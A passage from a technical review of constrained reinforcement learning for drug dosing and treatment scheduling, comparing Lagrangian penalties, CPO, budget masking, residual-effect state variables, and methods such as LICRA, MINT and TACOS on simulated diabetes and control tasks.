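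A neural network changes more gradually, so its swings are less abrupt, but the cause is the same. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this update sets the penalty weight by adding up past violations, so the weight reacts late and overshoots. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduced the swings by also using the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing, as a PID insulin pump does with glucose. The method of Zhang and colleagues also estimates the disturbances that affect the size of the violation, and it starts with a loose limit that tightens during training. On simulated benchmark tasks, it cut the rate of violations by up to 74 percent.

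The starting value of the Lagrange multiplier can also matter. In a driving task, *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) tried starting values from 4 to 6 with one common Lagrangian method. Higher values made the car follow its path less accurately without making it significantly safer. Someone training a dosing controller should expect to try several starting values and step sizes, and should check the final policy's treatment count directly.

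*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) handles the same average limit differently. At each update, the program runs the current policy and estimates how a small change would affect both reward and cost. It then looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost within the cap and stays close to the current policy. The estimates are only reliable for nearby policies, so a number $\delta$ limits how far the policy may move.

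Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one such update can exceed the cap:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le n + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from taking one action under the new policy and then returning to the old one. The bound is very loose when the controller looks far ahead. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. Even if $\epsilon$ were only 0.01 treatments, the policy could exceed its cap by 14 treatments without violating the bound. Actual overshoots are probably much smaller, but the bound can't guarantee that a policy stays within a limit of eight injections a year.

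Even a perfectly trained policy of either kind keeps only the average within the limit. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, tested a Lagrangian method and CPO on a simulated double pendulum with a safety budget. Both met the limit on average, but individual runs broke it. The policies had learned to favour performance from some starting positions and safety from others. A dosing controller could similarly overtreat patients who respond well and undertreat the rest while still meeting the limit on average.

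### Putting the budget in the state

To enforce a hard limit, the designer adds the remaining budget $b$ to the state. It starts at $n$ and falls with each treatment:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t - c(s_t, a_t)$$

*Action masking* then removes every action that uses more than $b_t$ before the controller chooses. With a budget of two injections, the controller can give one injection but not three.

Masking can never overspend, provided that doing nothing is free and always allowed. The proof takes a few lines:

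1. The budget starts at $b_0 = n \ge 0$.
2. Suppose that $b_t \ge 0$ at some step. Doing nothing costs 0, so the controller has at least one action to choose from.
3. Every available action costs at most $b_t$. Whichever one the controller chooses, $b_{t+1} = b_t - c(s_t, a_t) \ge 0$.
4. By induction, the budget is never negative. The total spent by step $t$ is $n - b_t$, so it never exceeds $n$.

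The proof makes no assumptions about the policy or the patient, so it holds even if the controller is untrained and acts at random or the training simulator was wrong. Neither a Lagrangian penalty nor CPO provides this guarantee.

The condition about doing nothing can fail in practice. Suppose the budget counts clinic visits and an eye patient must come at least every 12 weeks. With 36 weeks to cover and three visits left, the controller has to use the full 12 weeks each time. If it chose 8 weeks first, the other two visits could cover only 24 of the remaining 28 weeks. The mask therefore has to remove the 8-week option even though it fits within the visit budget. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* includes both the clock time and the number of interactions so far in its state, which is the information needed for this check.

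Doing nothing may also be dangerous even when it doesn't count toward the treatment limit. A person with type 1 diabetes who has used up the day's injections still needs insulin. Masking would keep to the limit but leave the patient without insulin, so the proof doesn't guarantee anything about the patient's health.

For a limit over a rolling period, the controller has to store more than one number. For paracetamol, it stores the times of recent doses, because each dose stops counting toward the limit when it is 24 hours old. The mask then removes any dose that would be the fifth within 24 hours, and the same kind of proof applies.

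### What goes wrong without the budget

With one dose, masking alone is enough, because only one action is left once the dose is gone and the controller doesn't need $b$ as an input. With two doses, the best action can depend on $b$. Suppose the patient may have two doses over the three visits, at most one per visit, and is moderate at the second visit. If both doses are left, the clinician should treat, because only two visits remain, including this one, and saving a dose gains nothing. If one dose is left, the clinician should wait, because the dose is worth 7 units at the last visit and only 4 now.

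A controller that observes the severity and the visit number but not the budget $b$ has to act the same way in both cases. It can avert at most 15.5 units on average, compared with 16.25 for a controller that also observes $b$. The visit number matters too, because the right action in a moderate state changes at the last visit.

Sootla and colleagues found the same kind of loss when they removed the remaining budget from the controller's state in the double-pendulum task. The policy left much of its budget unused and performed worse. Removing the budget from the state made little difference in a simpler pendulum task, where every run started from nearly the same position. The remaining budget at any moment was therefore similar from run to run, so the controller didn't need it as an input.

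Their own method, Sauté RL, keeps the budget in the state but uses a penalty instead of a mask. The controller can still choose an action that exceeds the budget, but from then on it receives a very large penalty at every step. In theory the penalty is infinite and the limit holds with probability one, but in a program the penalty has to be finite, and its size takes some tuning. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but there were more such runs at 10,000 and 100,000, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. In a harder navigation task, a few runs still exceeded the budget.

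Masking avoids this tuning, but the designer has to know how much of the limit an action will use before the controller takes it. That is easy when the limit is a number of injections, because each injection uses exactly one. The minutes of low blood glucose a dose will cause are known only later, so a limit on those minutes needs a penalty or a *shield*, a separate check that predicts the result of an action and blocks it if necessary.

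Two controllers that learn when to treat enforce the limit differently. LICRA, from *Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022), caps the number of actions with a large penalty. MINT, from *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (Mguni, Yang and colleagues), uses masking. When Mguni, Yang and colleagues replaced the mask with a small penalty and hid the remaining budget, one trained controller gave insulin 82.6 times a day against a cap of 40.

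### Doses that are still acting

Counting treatments doesn't tell the controller how much drug is still working. The simplest way to include this residual effect, $z$, is the stacking rule for repeated insulin doses:

$$z_{t+1} = \rho z_t + d_t$$

Here $d_t$ is the new dose and $\rho$ is the fraction of the effect that remains after one step. The single number $z$ can replace the whole dosing history if the drug fades this way. With $\rho = 0.7$, a patient who took 10 units two steps ago and a patient who took 7 units one step ago both have $z = 7$. If neither takes more, both values will fall to 4.9 and then 3.43 over the next two steps, so the controller does not need to distinguish between the two patients.

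The full state is then $(x, z, b)$, where $x$ is the patient's measured condition. It has the Markov property if the next condition depends only on $x$, $z$ and the new dose, because the next $z$ follows from the current $z$ and the dose, and the next $b$ follows from the current $b$ and the cost. If $z$ is missing, the controller learns a blend of the responses at different levels of active drug, which may be wrong for every patient.

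In *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without it. They trained controllers to give one virtual adult 0 to 5 units of insulin, aiming for a glucose level between 100 and 150 mg/dL. An episode ended if glucose fell below 70 or rose above 200. One deep Q-network received only the glucose reading, and a second also received the residual insulin. A third used a recurrent network, which can remember past readings and doses, with a history of 15 steps.

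The controller given only glucose readings scored little better than a fixed rule that gave more insulin for higher readings. During training it tended to overdose while glucose was high, and episodes then ended in hypoglycaemia. Once trained, it gave 1 unit at every step, because its input did not show when earlier doses had made another unnecessary. The controller that was also given residual insulin gave 1 unit at a time too, but skipped doses when enough insulin was still active. None of its ten test episodes ended in hypoglycaemia. The recurrent network got a similar overall score but often overdosed after meals. It also took about 360 minutes per 10,000 training episodes, compared with 129 for the network that received $z$ directly.

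These results come from a single virtual patient, and Basu and colleagues had removed sensor noise and narrowed the range of glucose levels. They still show that a network can fail because it lacks one number that is easy to calculate. The loss is smaller when the controller can work out the residual effect from other inputs. Hiding $z$ from MINT, which could still see its last 12 insulin doses, lowered time in range by only 2.2 percentage points in one training run.

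The simple rule for $z$ has two weaknesses. One is that $\rho$ differs between patients. After five steps, about a sixth of a dose remains if $\rho$ is 0.7 and about a third if it is 0.8, so a controller using the wrong value would misjudge every later dose.

The other weakness is how the rule handles delay. It assumes that a dose has its full effect at the next step and then fades, which isn't true of insulin. A patient who has just injected 7 units and a patient who injected 10 units earlier may have the same $z$, but the first patient's insulin has hardly begun to work. Basu and colleagues named delay as a separate problem and left it unsolved.

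For a known delay, the designer can add a second variable. Let $u$ be the insulin still under the skin, and suppose that half of it moves into the active pool at each step:

$$u_{t+1} = 0.5\,u_t + d_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = 0.7\,z_t + 0.5\,u_t$$

After a single dose of 10 units, the active amount $z$ over the next five steps is 0, 5, 6, 5.45 and 4.44. The effect now rises before it fades, and the state is Markov again if it contains both $u$ and $z$. This requires estimating a second rate for each patient. If the delay itself varies from day to day, no fixed formula will be exact, and a network with a memory of past readings may do better.

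### Which limit suits which purpose

An average limit suits a resource that many patients share. Suppose a clinic has 600 patients like those in the three-visit example and a second dose does them no harm. The average-limit rule is expected to use 600 doses in total, with a standard deviation of 20. A stock of 640 would be enough about 98 percent of the time, and the clinic would avert 450 more units of harm than by giving each patient one dose. This assumes that patients become severe independently. In an outbreak, many would need treatment at once and the stock could run out early, so the clinic would still need a mask on the shared stock to rule out treatment when no doses are left.

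A hard limit is right for toxicity because giving one patient a lower dose doesn't protect another patient's heart. According to Pfizer's label for doxorubicin, a total dose of 400 mg/m² causes heart damage in 3–5 percent of patients. If half the patients received 300 and half received 500, the average would still be 400, but the label's figures imply that 3.5–11 percent would have heart damage. The risk rises faster than the dose, so a limit on the average dose can increase the total harm as well as distribute it unfairly.

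A designer could also limit the average number of treatments among the patients who receive the most, such as the top 1 percent. Sootla and colleagues tried this approach with simulated robots. It failed in one task. In others it came closer to enforcing a hard limit, but a significant number of runs could still exceed it. There is little reason to accept this when limiting the number of treatments, because masking enforces that limit exactly and is simple to program.

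An average limit can be enforced without a multiplier. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, include the accumulated violation in the state and penalize further violations more heavily as it grows. The reward function stays fixed, whereas a changing multiplier keeps changing the reward that the controller is trying to learn. They proved that the total violation over $T$ decisions grows no faster than roughly $\sqrt{T}$. Going from 100 decisions to 10,000 would therefore multiply the bound on the total by about ten and cut the bound per decision to about a tenth. This guarantee may be acceptable for a limit on clinic staff time, but it allows real violations along the way.

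### What each costs in training

Lagrangian training doesn't change how the patient's state is represented, but it needs a second value estimate, for the cost, and a multiplier that can be hard to tune. Policies also exceed the limit during training. This does no harm in a simulator, but it rules out learning on patients when the limit protects their safety.

Including the budget in the state makes the problem larger. A Q-learning table with 100 patient states and four dose options has 400 entries. Adding nine budget levels (0 to 8) and 20 levels of residual effect increases this to 72,000. A neural network can avoid much of this growth by generalising between similar states, but Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a Lagrangian method can learn from fewer samples.

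Some of that extra training is avoidable. The budget changes by a known rule, and the patient's response to a dose doesn't depend on how many doses are left, so one simulated step can update the estimates for every budget level that would have allowed the action. Sootla and colleagues also trained a single policy on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100. It kept to budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than a policy trained only on a budget of 60. In a clinic, one controller could then serve patients with different limits without retraining.

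Masking can also limit exploration late in the year. If a controller with eight injections a year explores by treating in half of all weeks, it runs out after about 16 weeks on average. It then learns nothing about when to treat from the rest of the simulated year. Starting some episodes late in the year, with a random number of injections left, lets it learn about treatment decisions in those weeks too.

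## Learning at each moment whether to treat

A controller that decides every five minutes and may treat up to 40 times a day must do nothing at 248 or more of its 288 steps. Masking prevents a 41st treatment, but it doesn't help the controller choose which 40 steps to use. Two methods, LICRA and MINT, learn when to treat separately from how much to give. Both draw on *impulse control*, a branch of control theory for problems in which every action carries a penalty, so the controller acts only occasionally.

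*Stochastic Games with Minimally Bounded Action Costs* (2024) describes impulse control as an extension of *optimal stopping*, the problem of choosing the best time to take a single action, such as selling a house. In impulse control, the controller can act many times and must also choose the size of each action. Economists use it to study investors who pay a fee on every trade. In 2024 there was still little research on learning such policies from experience.

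### Comparing treatment with waiting

At each step, the controller compares the value of treating, less its cost, with the value of waiting:

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{\underbrace{\max_{a \neq 0}\big[R(s,a) - c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big]}_{\text{treat now}},\ \underbrace{R(s,0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')}_{\text{wait}}\Big\}$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the cost of giving dose $a$ in state $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states $s'$ that may follow. Suppose the immediate reward is 0 either way, the best dose leads to a state worth 14, and waiting leads to a state worth 11. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an injection cost of 2 points, treating is worth $0.99 \times 14 - 2 = 11.86$ and waiting is worth 10.89, so the controller treats. With an injection cost of 3.5 points, treating is worth 10.36, so the controller waits. The value of waiting includes the option of treating five minutes later,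 when a new glucose reading is available.

The penalty for treating needs a fixed part that doesn't depend on the dose. If each injection adds a penalty of 2 points plus 0.1 per unit, one injection of 6 units adds 2.6 points, while three injections of 2 units add 6.6. Without the fixed part, both plans would add 0.6, so the penalty wouldn't discourage frequent small doses.

A treatment budget has a similar effect, because a treatment used now isn't available later. In the earlier example with three visits and one dose, treating a moderate patient at the first visit averts 4 units of harm but uses a dose that is worth 8.5 if kept. The value of keeping the dose falls to 7 at the second visit and zero at the last. A controller whose state includes the remaining budget can learn these changing values, which a fixed penalty per treatment can't represent.

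### LICRA: one policy proposes, another decides

Mguni, Sootla and colleagues posted LICRA in 2022 and describe it as the first learning framework for impulse control that they know of. It takes three steps at each decision:

1. A proposing policy picks an action. In a dosing problem, this could be 4 units of insulin.
2. A deciding policy either approves the action or chooses to do nothing.
3. The program records what happened. The deciding policy learns from every step, but the proposing policy learns only from steps at which its action went ahead.

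Separating the two decisions doesn't change which policy is best. Ordinary Q-learning with zero as one of the possible doses would eventually find the same policy, because the largest value over all doses, including zero, is the larger of the two terms in the equation. Separation is meant to make learning faster. This is most plausible when doses are continuous, because an ordinary policy must then pick exactly zero out of infinitely many values to do nothing.

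One of the test problems shows why waiting can be useful. A program starts in one corner of a six-by-six grid and earns a reward only in the opposite corner. It loses 1 point for every move, but near the start a wind pushes it diagonally toward the goal without a penalty. The best policy is to wait for two steps and then make a single jump. Similarly, a clinician may hold off on treating a problem that is already improving.

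Mguni, Sootla and colleagues proved that a version of LICRA that uses a Q-learning table converges to the best policy. The proof assumes that the system's behaviour doesn't change over time, which is rarely true of a patient for long. It also doesn't cover the neural networks used in the main experiments.

Those experiments used a finance problem, simulated driving and a simulated moon landing, and none involved real or virtual patients. In the finance problem, the program could move money between a risky asset and a safe one, shifting a tenth of its holding in either asset each time for a fee of 1 point. LICRA's average final score was 26.4, compared with 19.6 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning method. In the driving task, LICRA scored 2.63 and PPO scored 0.24. On the moon landing, the best version of LICRA scored 98.0, compared with 61.2 for soft actor-critic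 (SAC), another standard method.

In another driving test, the car had to stop inside a target zone on a road 500 units long. LICRA's advantage over PPO was large when the zone covered 50 units and shrank as the zone grew, but it did not disappear even when the zone covered the whole road. This suggests that separating the decisions helps most when few states require action, as is likely under a tight treatment budget.

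LICRA also has an extension, backed by a mathematical proof, that caps the number of actions. The budget experiment didn't test this cap. It limited fuel instead, and the car used fuel in proportion to how hard it accelerated or braked. The car could therefore accelerate or brake very often, as long as it did so gently.

### MINT: choosing between fast and slow treatments

MINT applies the same idea to treatments that act at different speeds. Its *selector* chooses between doing nothing, a fast-acting intervention and a long-acting one, while two other policies set the amounts. Mguni, Yang and colleagues express the choice as

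$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \,\in\, \{0,\,F,\,L\}} Q_m(x, z, b)$$

where $Q_0$, $Q_F$ and $Q_L$ are the values of doing nothing, a fast-acting treatment and a long-acting treatment. The state contains the patient's condition $x$, the residual effect $z$ and the remaining budget $b$, as in the previous section. When few treatments remain, the long-acting option may have the highest value because a single dose covers many steps.

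A long-acting dose adds to whatever is still active from earlier doses, and the selector can give a fast-acting dose five minutes later if the patient needs one. An older approach uses *options*, short-term policies that the program follows until a stopping condition is met. Options can generally react to new readings while they run, but the simpler ones in the diabetes test repeat the same doses for three steps, or 15 minutes, so the controller can't choose a new dose if glucose suddenly falls during that time.

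### The diabetes test

In the 2026 version of their paper, Mguni, Yang and colleagues tested MINT on one virtual adolescent with type 1 diabetes and one meal scenario. The scenario has three main meals, averaging 25 to 40 g of carbohydrate each, and occasional snacks. The patient may skip any main meal. A test day lasts 24 hours, or 288 steps. The budget was 40 treatments a day, at most 12 of them fast-acting. Every method had the same shield.

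The study compared MINT with six other methods. The most informative comparison is with an ordinary SAC policy that receives the same information as MINT, including $z$ and $b$, but sets both kinds of dose at every step without a selector. Two methods used the 15-minute options, and only one of these received the residual effect as an input. The others were PPO, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). Each method trained for 200,000 steps, about 690 simulated days, in five runs with different random seeds.

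| Method | Time in range | Average glucose (mg/dL) | Insulin per day (units) | Training updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINT | 90.9% | 153.5 | 4.38 | 195,001 |
| Options, residual effect visible | 69.5% | 168.4 | 3.79 | 195,009 |
| Options, residual effect hidden | 65.8% | 171.0 | 3.55 | 195,012 |
| Ordinary policy (SAC) | 64.7% | 171.7 | 3.71 | 195,000 |
| PPO | 12.6% | 295.3 | 0.57 | 1,000 |
| CPO | 11.9% | 314.2 | 0.34 | 50 |
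| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 11.1% | 297.3 | 0.50 | 1,000 |

MINT's worst run reached 89.5 percent, while the best of the 30 other runs reached 85.6 percent, so its lead is unlikely to come from one lucky training run. But five runs on the same patient provide no evidence about anyone else. Mguni, Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and state that the results don't establish clinical safety or efficacy. They also chose MINT's settings using the same test days, which may have favoured it. MINT's networks have about 66 percent more adjustable parameters than the ordinary policy's, so the selector isn't the only difference between them.

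No method spent any time below 70 mg/dL, so this test does not show that MINT avoids hypoglycaemia better than the others. An earlier version of the test, which described the shield as part of MINT, appeared to show a large safety advantage for MINT. Across three meal scenarios, MINT spent no time below range, while the competing methods spent 12.8 to 27.4 percent of the time there in all but one comparison. The two versions differ in several ways, but the shield is the most likely reason the gap disappeared.

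The test also gives little evidence that MINT can combine two kinds of insulin. In every run it gave 40 long-acting doses and no fast-acting ones. The "long-acting" insulin in the model loses 10 percent of its residual effect every five minutes, so about half is gone after 33 minutes. The simulator adds its own absorption delay, but real background insulin such as Lantus lasts about a day. MINT was in effect topping up short-lived insulin about every half hour, which is more like using a pump than injecting with a pen, since a person on injections might manage four a day. The amounts are also unrealistic, because adolescents with type 1 diabetes usually need tens of units of insulin a day.

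It is also unclear how much of the timing came from the selector. The shield and the budget mask blocked a proposed treatment at 81 percent of MINT's steps, and MINT gave its 40 treatments at another 14 percent. If the shield always cancelled doses rather than reducing them, the selector chose to wait at only about 5 percent of steps. Mguni, Yang and colleagues explain that MINT keeps residual insulin just below the shield's cap for most of the day, so it often reaches the cap. A fixed rule that requested long-acting insulin at every step and let the shield block the excess might therefore do almost as well, but none of the six comparison methods was such a rule.

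The ordinary policy had the same shield but spent 26 percentage points less time in range, so the shield can't explain the whole result. On one test day that Mguni, Yang and colleagues examined closely, the ordinary policy gave no insulin for the first 6.25 hours, and glucose climbed to 255 mg/dL. MINT started treating at the first step and kept glucose between 127 and 179 mg/dL all day. It used its last treatment after 18.8 hours and gave no doses for the remaining five-plus hours. The test ended at 24 hours, so it didn't show how glucose would have behaved the next morning.

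Most of the difficulty seems to come from the treatment limit. The controller from the previous section that had a small penalty instead of a mask gave insulin 82.6 times a day and reached 96.7 percent time in range. It had already reached 98.3 percent after a tenth of its training. In the matching run with the hard limit, MINT reached 91.0 percent, so keeping to 40 treatments lowered time in range by 5.6 percentage points.

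The current diabetes test uses only one hard limit. An earlier version of MINT was tested with several, and its results did not improve steadily as the budget grew. Average time in range was 33.7 percent with a budget of 40 treatments, 58.2 percent with 50, 43.9 percent with 70 and 84.4 percent with 90. A larger budget can't make the best possible policy worse, because the controller can leave treatments unused. The drop at 70 therefore probably reflects poor training, which could also occur when someone retrains a controller for a different limit.

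### Why the penalty-based methods gave so little insulin

The two methods designed to respect average limits, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty and CPO, did worst. They avoided hypoglycaemia by giving less than an eighth of MINT's daily insulin. The virtual patient starts each day in range, but without enough insulin, glucose rises above 180 mg/dL after 32 steps and stays there. PPO with a Lagrangian penalty scored 11.1 percent in all five runs, exactly what a controller would get for those first 32 of 288 steps alone.

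Average glucose was around 300 mg/dL under these methods, which would be dangerous for a real patient. Zero time below range is therefore weak evidence that a controller is safe unless time in range and total insulin are also reported.

A penalty on each treatment can cause *under-dosing* because the controller receives the penalty immediately, while the benefit of insulin appears an hour or more later. Early in training, before the controller has learned to connect an injection with the later improvement, giving no insulin looks like the best choice. If the controller then stops trying larger doses, it may never learn that they help.

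However, Mguni, Yang and colleagues caution that these methods may have performed poorly simply because they had too few policy updates. MINT and the ordinary policy updated their networks after almost every step. PPO collects 2,000 steps before each round of learning and made 1,000 updates, and CPO made only 50. Plain PPO's result supports this explanation, since plain PPO had no Lagrangian penalty and still reached only 12.6 percent. A fairer comparison would train each method until it stopped improving.

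The Lagrangian penalty was also stricter than MINT's budget. It was meant to limit *proposed* treatments to 40 a day, including those that the shield or mask then blocked. MINT's budget counted only treatments that went ahead, and the shield and mask blocked MINT's proposals at about 234 steps a day. The experiment shows that a penalty can leave a patient almost untreated without any obvious safety violation, but not that penalty-based training generally has this effect.

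### Why some methods show more than 40 treatments

The budget of 40 in the diabetes test appears to count the steps at which the controller treats, whereas an "activation" is one dose of one kind of insulin. The ordinary policy's average of 43.8 activations a day therefore does not necessarily exceed the budget.

| Method | Fast-acting doses | Long-acting doses | Activations | Steps with treatment |
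|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINT | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Ordinary policy | 12.0 | 31.8 | 43.8 | 40 |

The ordinary policy gave both kinds of insulin in the same step an average of 3.8 times a day. Each of these steps counts once toward the budget but produces two activations. MINT's selector can choose only one kind at a time, so its budget count always equals its activation count.

A clinic has to decide whether it wants to limit interruptions or injections. Both methods met the limit if it applies to interruptions, but the ordinary policy exceeded it if it applies to injections, because taking two kinds of insulin at once usually means two injections. This difference doesn't explain MINT's better result, since the ordinary policy had the same number of occasions to treat and gave more doses.

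### Tight budgets in a running task

Mguni, Yang and colleagues also varied the budget in HalfCheetah, a standard test in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The robot had one actuator with an immediate effect and one with a lasting effect. Each trial lasted 1,000 steps, and the score was the total reward. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the difference between MINT and the ordinary policy, based on five training runs of each.

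| Budget | MINT | Ordinary policy | Difference (interval) | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.8 | 7.8 | 7.0 (−9.9 to 23.9) | 0.314 | 0.419 |
| 100 | 34.3 | 19.1 | 15.2 (−17.1 to 47.5) | 0.262 | 0.419 |
| 200 | 196.5 | 29.4 | 167.1 (−10.7 to 345.0) | 0.059 | 0.238 |
| None | 1,650.5 | 1,675.7 | −25.2 (−1,573.3 to 1,522.9) | 0.966 | 0.966 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Researchers often treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a difference. But when four budgets are tested, at least one value would fall below 0.05 about 19 percent of the time ($1 - 0.95^4$) if the methods were equally good and the tests were independent. The corrected values account for this. No value is below 0.05 before or after the correction (the smallest original value was 0.059), so the correction doesn't change the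 conclusion.

Mguni, Yang and colleagues instead emphasise that MINT scored higher at all three limited budgets. If the methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about one time in eight. The gap was also widest at the largest of these budgets, although one might expect good timing to matter most when actions are scarcest.

The way activations were counted gave MINT an advantage in this task. Each actuator used counts against the budget, and the ordinary policy uses both whenever it acts. A budget of 50 therefore let it act at only 25 steps, while MINT could act at 50. An ordinary policy that could leave one actuator off might perform much closer to MINT. The ordinary policy in the diabetes test could do this.

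A second series of tests, without a budget, varied how long the lasting actuator's effect persisted, to see whether a separate selector becomes more useful as effects last longer. That would be a strong argument for using one with long-acting drugs. MINT's lead was 2,522 points when the effect didn't persist and 3,084 when half of it remained after each step. The lead disappeared when 90 percent remained and was 630 when 98 percent remained. It didn't grow steadily with persistence, and none of the differences was significant after correction.

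The selector can also fail completely. With 90 percent persistence and no budget, four of MINT's five runs scored between 2,146 and 2,197, but the fifth scored −399. In that run, the selector chose the lasting actuator for 99.8 percent of actions, compared with less than 1 percent in the successful runs. The residual effect was also more than 300 times as high as in the other runs. Mguni, Yang and colleagues note that the residual effect is available while the controller is running, so an alarm based on it could catch such a failure before the final score is known.

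## Choosing when to see and treat the patient next

LICRA and MINT decide at every step whether to treat, which suits a patient whose glucose sensor reports every five minutes. In much of medicine, new information comes only with the next blood test or visit. At each of these clinical interactions, the clinician sets the treatment and decides when the next interaction will be. A controller for this kind of care has to learn both choices together, often with at most $K$ interactions, and it can't correct a mistake until the next interaction.

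### Decisions at unequal intervals

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with sepsis at 8 a.m., sets the rate of intravenous fluid and asks for a new assessment at noon. If the patient looked better, the doctor might choose 8 p.m. instead. A *semi-Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process in which the time between decisions can vary like this. The value of a decision is then

$$Q(s_k, a_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{k+1} + \gamma^{\Delta t_k} \max_{a'} Q(s_{k+1}, a')\right]$$

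where $\Delta t_k$ is the time until the next decision and $r_{k+1}$ is the discounted reward collected in the meantime. When the controller chooses the timing, the action $a_k$ includes the interval as well as the treatment.

Suppose the controller earns 1 point for every hour in which the patient is stable, and $\gamma$ is 0.99 per hour. If the patient stays stable from 8 a.m. until noon, those four hours earn 3.94 points. If the patient's state at noon is worth 20 points, returning then has a total value of $3.94 + 0.99^4 \times 20 = 23.15$. If the doctor waits until 8 p.m., the patient may be stable for only the first eight hours, which earn 7.73 points, and end up in a state worth 15. Waiting would then have a total value of $7.73 + 0.99^{12} \times 15 = 21.02$, so returning at noon is better. A cap on interactions can reverse this choice, because using the last interaction at noon would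 make the state at noon worth less. If that state were worth less than about 17.8 points, waiting until 8 p.m. would be better.

The doctor could also leave instructions instead of a fixed fluid rate, such as "halve the rate once urine output recovers, and call me at noon or as soon as oxygen saturation drops below 90 percent". These instructions are an *option* as defined in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), and the option ends at noon or at the early call. The early call requires a nurse or monitor to watch the patient, and it counts as an interaction.

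Medical researchers have mostly ignored unequal intervals. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviews 50 healthcare studies of reinforcement learning from stored records. Researchers forced the data into equal time steps in 43 of these studies and explicitly modelled irregular decision times in only one.

Frost and colleagues then measured how much this hurts performance, using 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. A controller changed the insulin infusion at random intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours, and three learning methods trained on the resulting records. When the records were averaged into 4-hour steps, all three did worse than the controller that had produced the data, and up to 60 percent worse than the same methods trained on the original timings. Splitting each interval into separate 10-minute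 decisions also hurt performance, because it trains a controller as if it could correct the dose every 10 minutes, although a dose may run for 2 hours. The test shows that a controller should take elapsed time into account, but because the intervals were random, it doesn't show that a controller can choose good times itself.

### Kidney transplant follow-up

In *Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes in Continuous Time*, Hua, Mei and colleagues (2020) made an earlier attempt to choose visit times, using Bayesian statistics. They studied follow-up after kidney transplants, when patients take tacrolimus to stop the immune system from rejecting the new organ. Too little raises the risk of rejection, while too much can damage the kidney over time. At each visit, the doctor measures creatinine, a sign of how well the kidney is working, then sets the dose and the date of the next visit.

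The method has two steps. The first fits a joint model of visits, doses, creatinine and survival of the transplant to the records of 947 patients from Nantes. The chance of a visit on day $t$ has two parts:

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0 + \alpha_j\, f(t - t_j)$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is a constant baseline rate, $t_j$ is the day of the last visit, and $f$ is a curve that rises to a peak and then falls. The factor $\alpha_j$ depends on the creatinine level at the last visit, so a patient with a worrying result is likely to return soon. The second step simulates a patient's future many times with different plausible values of the model's parameters. It then adjusts the visit and dosing rules to lengthen predicted survival. The resulting rules therefore reflect uncertainty about how the patient will respond.

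For one 60-year-old patient, the optimised rule lowered the baseline visit rate from about one every 66 days to one every 101 days, and moved the rate's peak from 4.4 to 3.1 days after the previous visit. The patient would come less often overall but sooner after a high creatinine reading. Predicted median survival of the transplant rose from 1,793 to 1,895 days for this patient, and from 5,191 to 5,628 days for a 28-year-old patient.

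Hua and colleagues also compared the method with fixed visits every one, three or six months in simulated data, optimising the doses in every case. The method's visit times gave longer predicted survival than all three schedules, with about as many visits as the three-month schedule. This is good evidence that timing can matter separately from the number of visits, at least if the model is right. But they used the same model to choose the rules and to predict their benefit, and the detailed results cover only two patients from each dataset. The method also relies on the records containing everything that influenced the doctors' decisions.

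A designer can add a per-visit penalty to this method, but the method has no hard cap on visits, so some patients could still get too many.

### TACOS: choosing an action and how long to hold it

*When to Sense and Control?* (Treven, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) presents TACOS, a general method that can cap the number of interactions. At each interaction, the policy chooses an action and how long to hold it, between a minimum and a maximum time. Nobody measures the system or changes the action until that time is up, so the policy, unlike most options, can't react to new readings in the meantime.

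One version caps the number of interactions and adds the time left and the number of interactions so far to the state, much like a treatment budget. Treven and colleagues proved that this problem is equivalent to the original continuous-time problem, so standard learning methods such as SAC and PPO can solve it without modification. A second version has no cap but penalizes each interaction.

One test task was to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. With a penalty of 0.1 per interaction, the policy needed 24 interactions instead of 200. It held the maximum force for long stretches on the way up, then made frequent adjustments at the top, where the pendulum is unstable. With a strict limit of five interactions, it could still complete the task.

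TACOS also did considerably better than spacing the same number of interactions equally, especially when there were few of them. The advantage was clearest in a simulated greenhouse and in a task where the pendulum had to come to rest hanging down. Both systems settle into a stable state, so early interactions matter more than late ones. The same may be true of a recovering patient. The policy generally interacted more often when the simulated systems behaved more randomly, as a clinician would with an unpredictable patient.

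None of these tests involved patients, and TACOS with SAC needed about 6,000 episodes to learn the pendulum task. A version that also learns a model of the system needed fewer, and *Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (2025) combines the same kind of timing with a different way of exploring. TACOS also has no safety constraint, which matters more for medicine. Harm between interactions lowers the reward, but a large enough benefit elsewhere can offset this loss.

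### Safety between interactions

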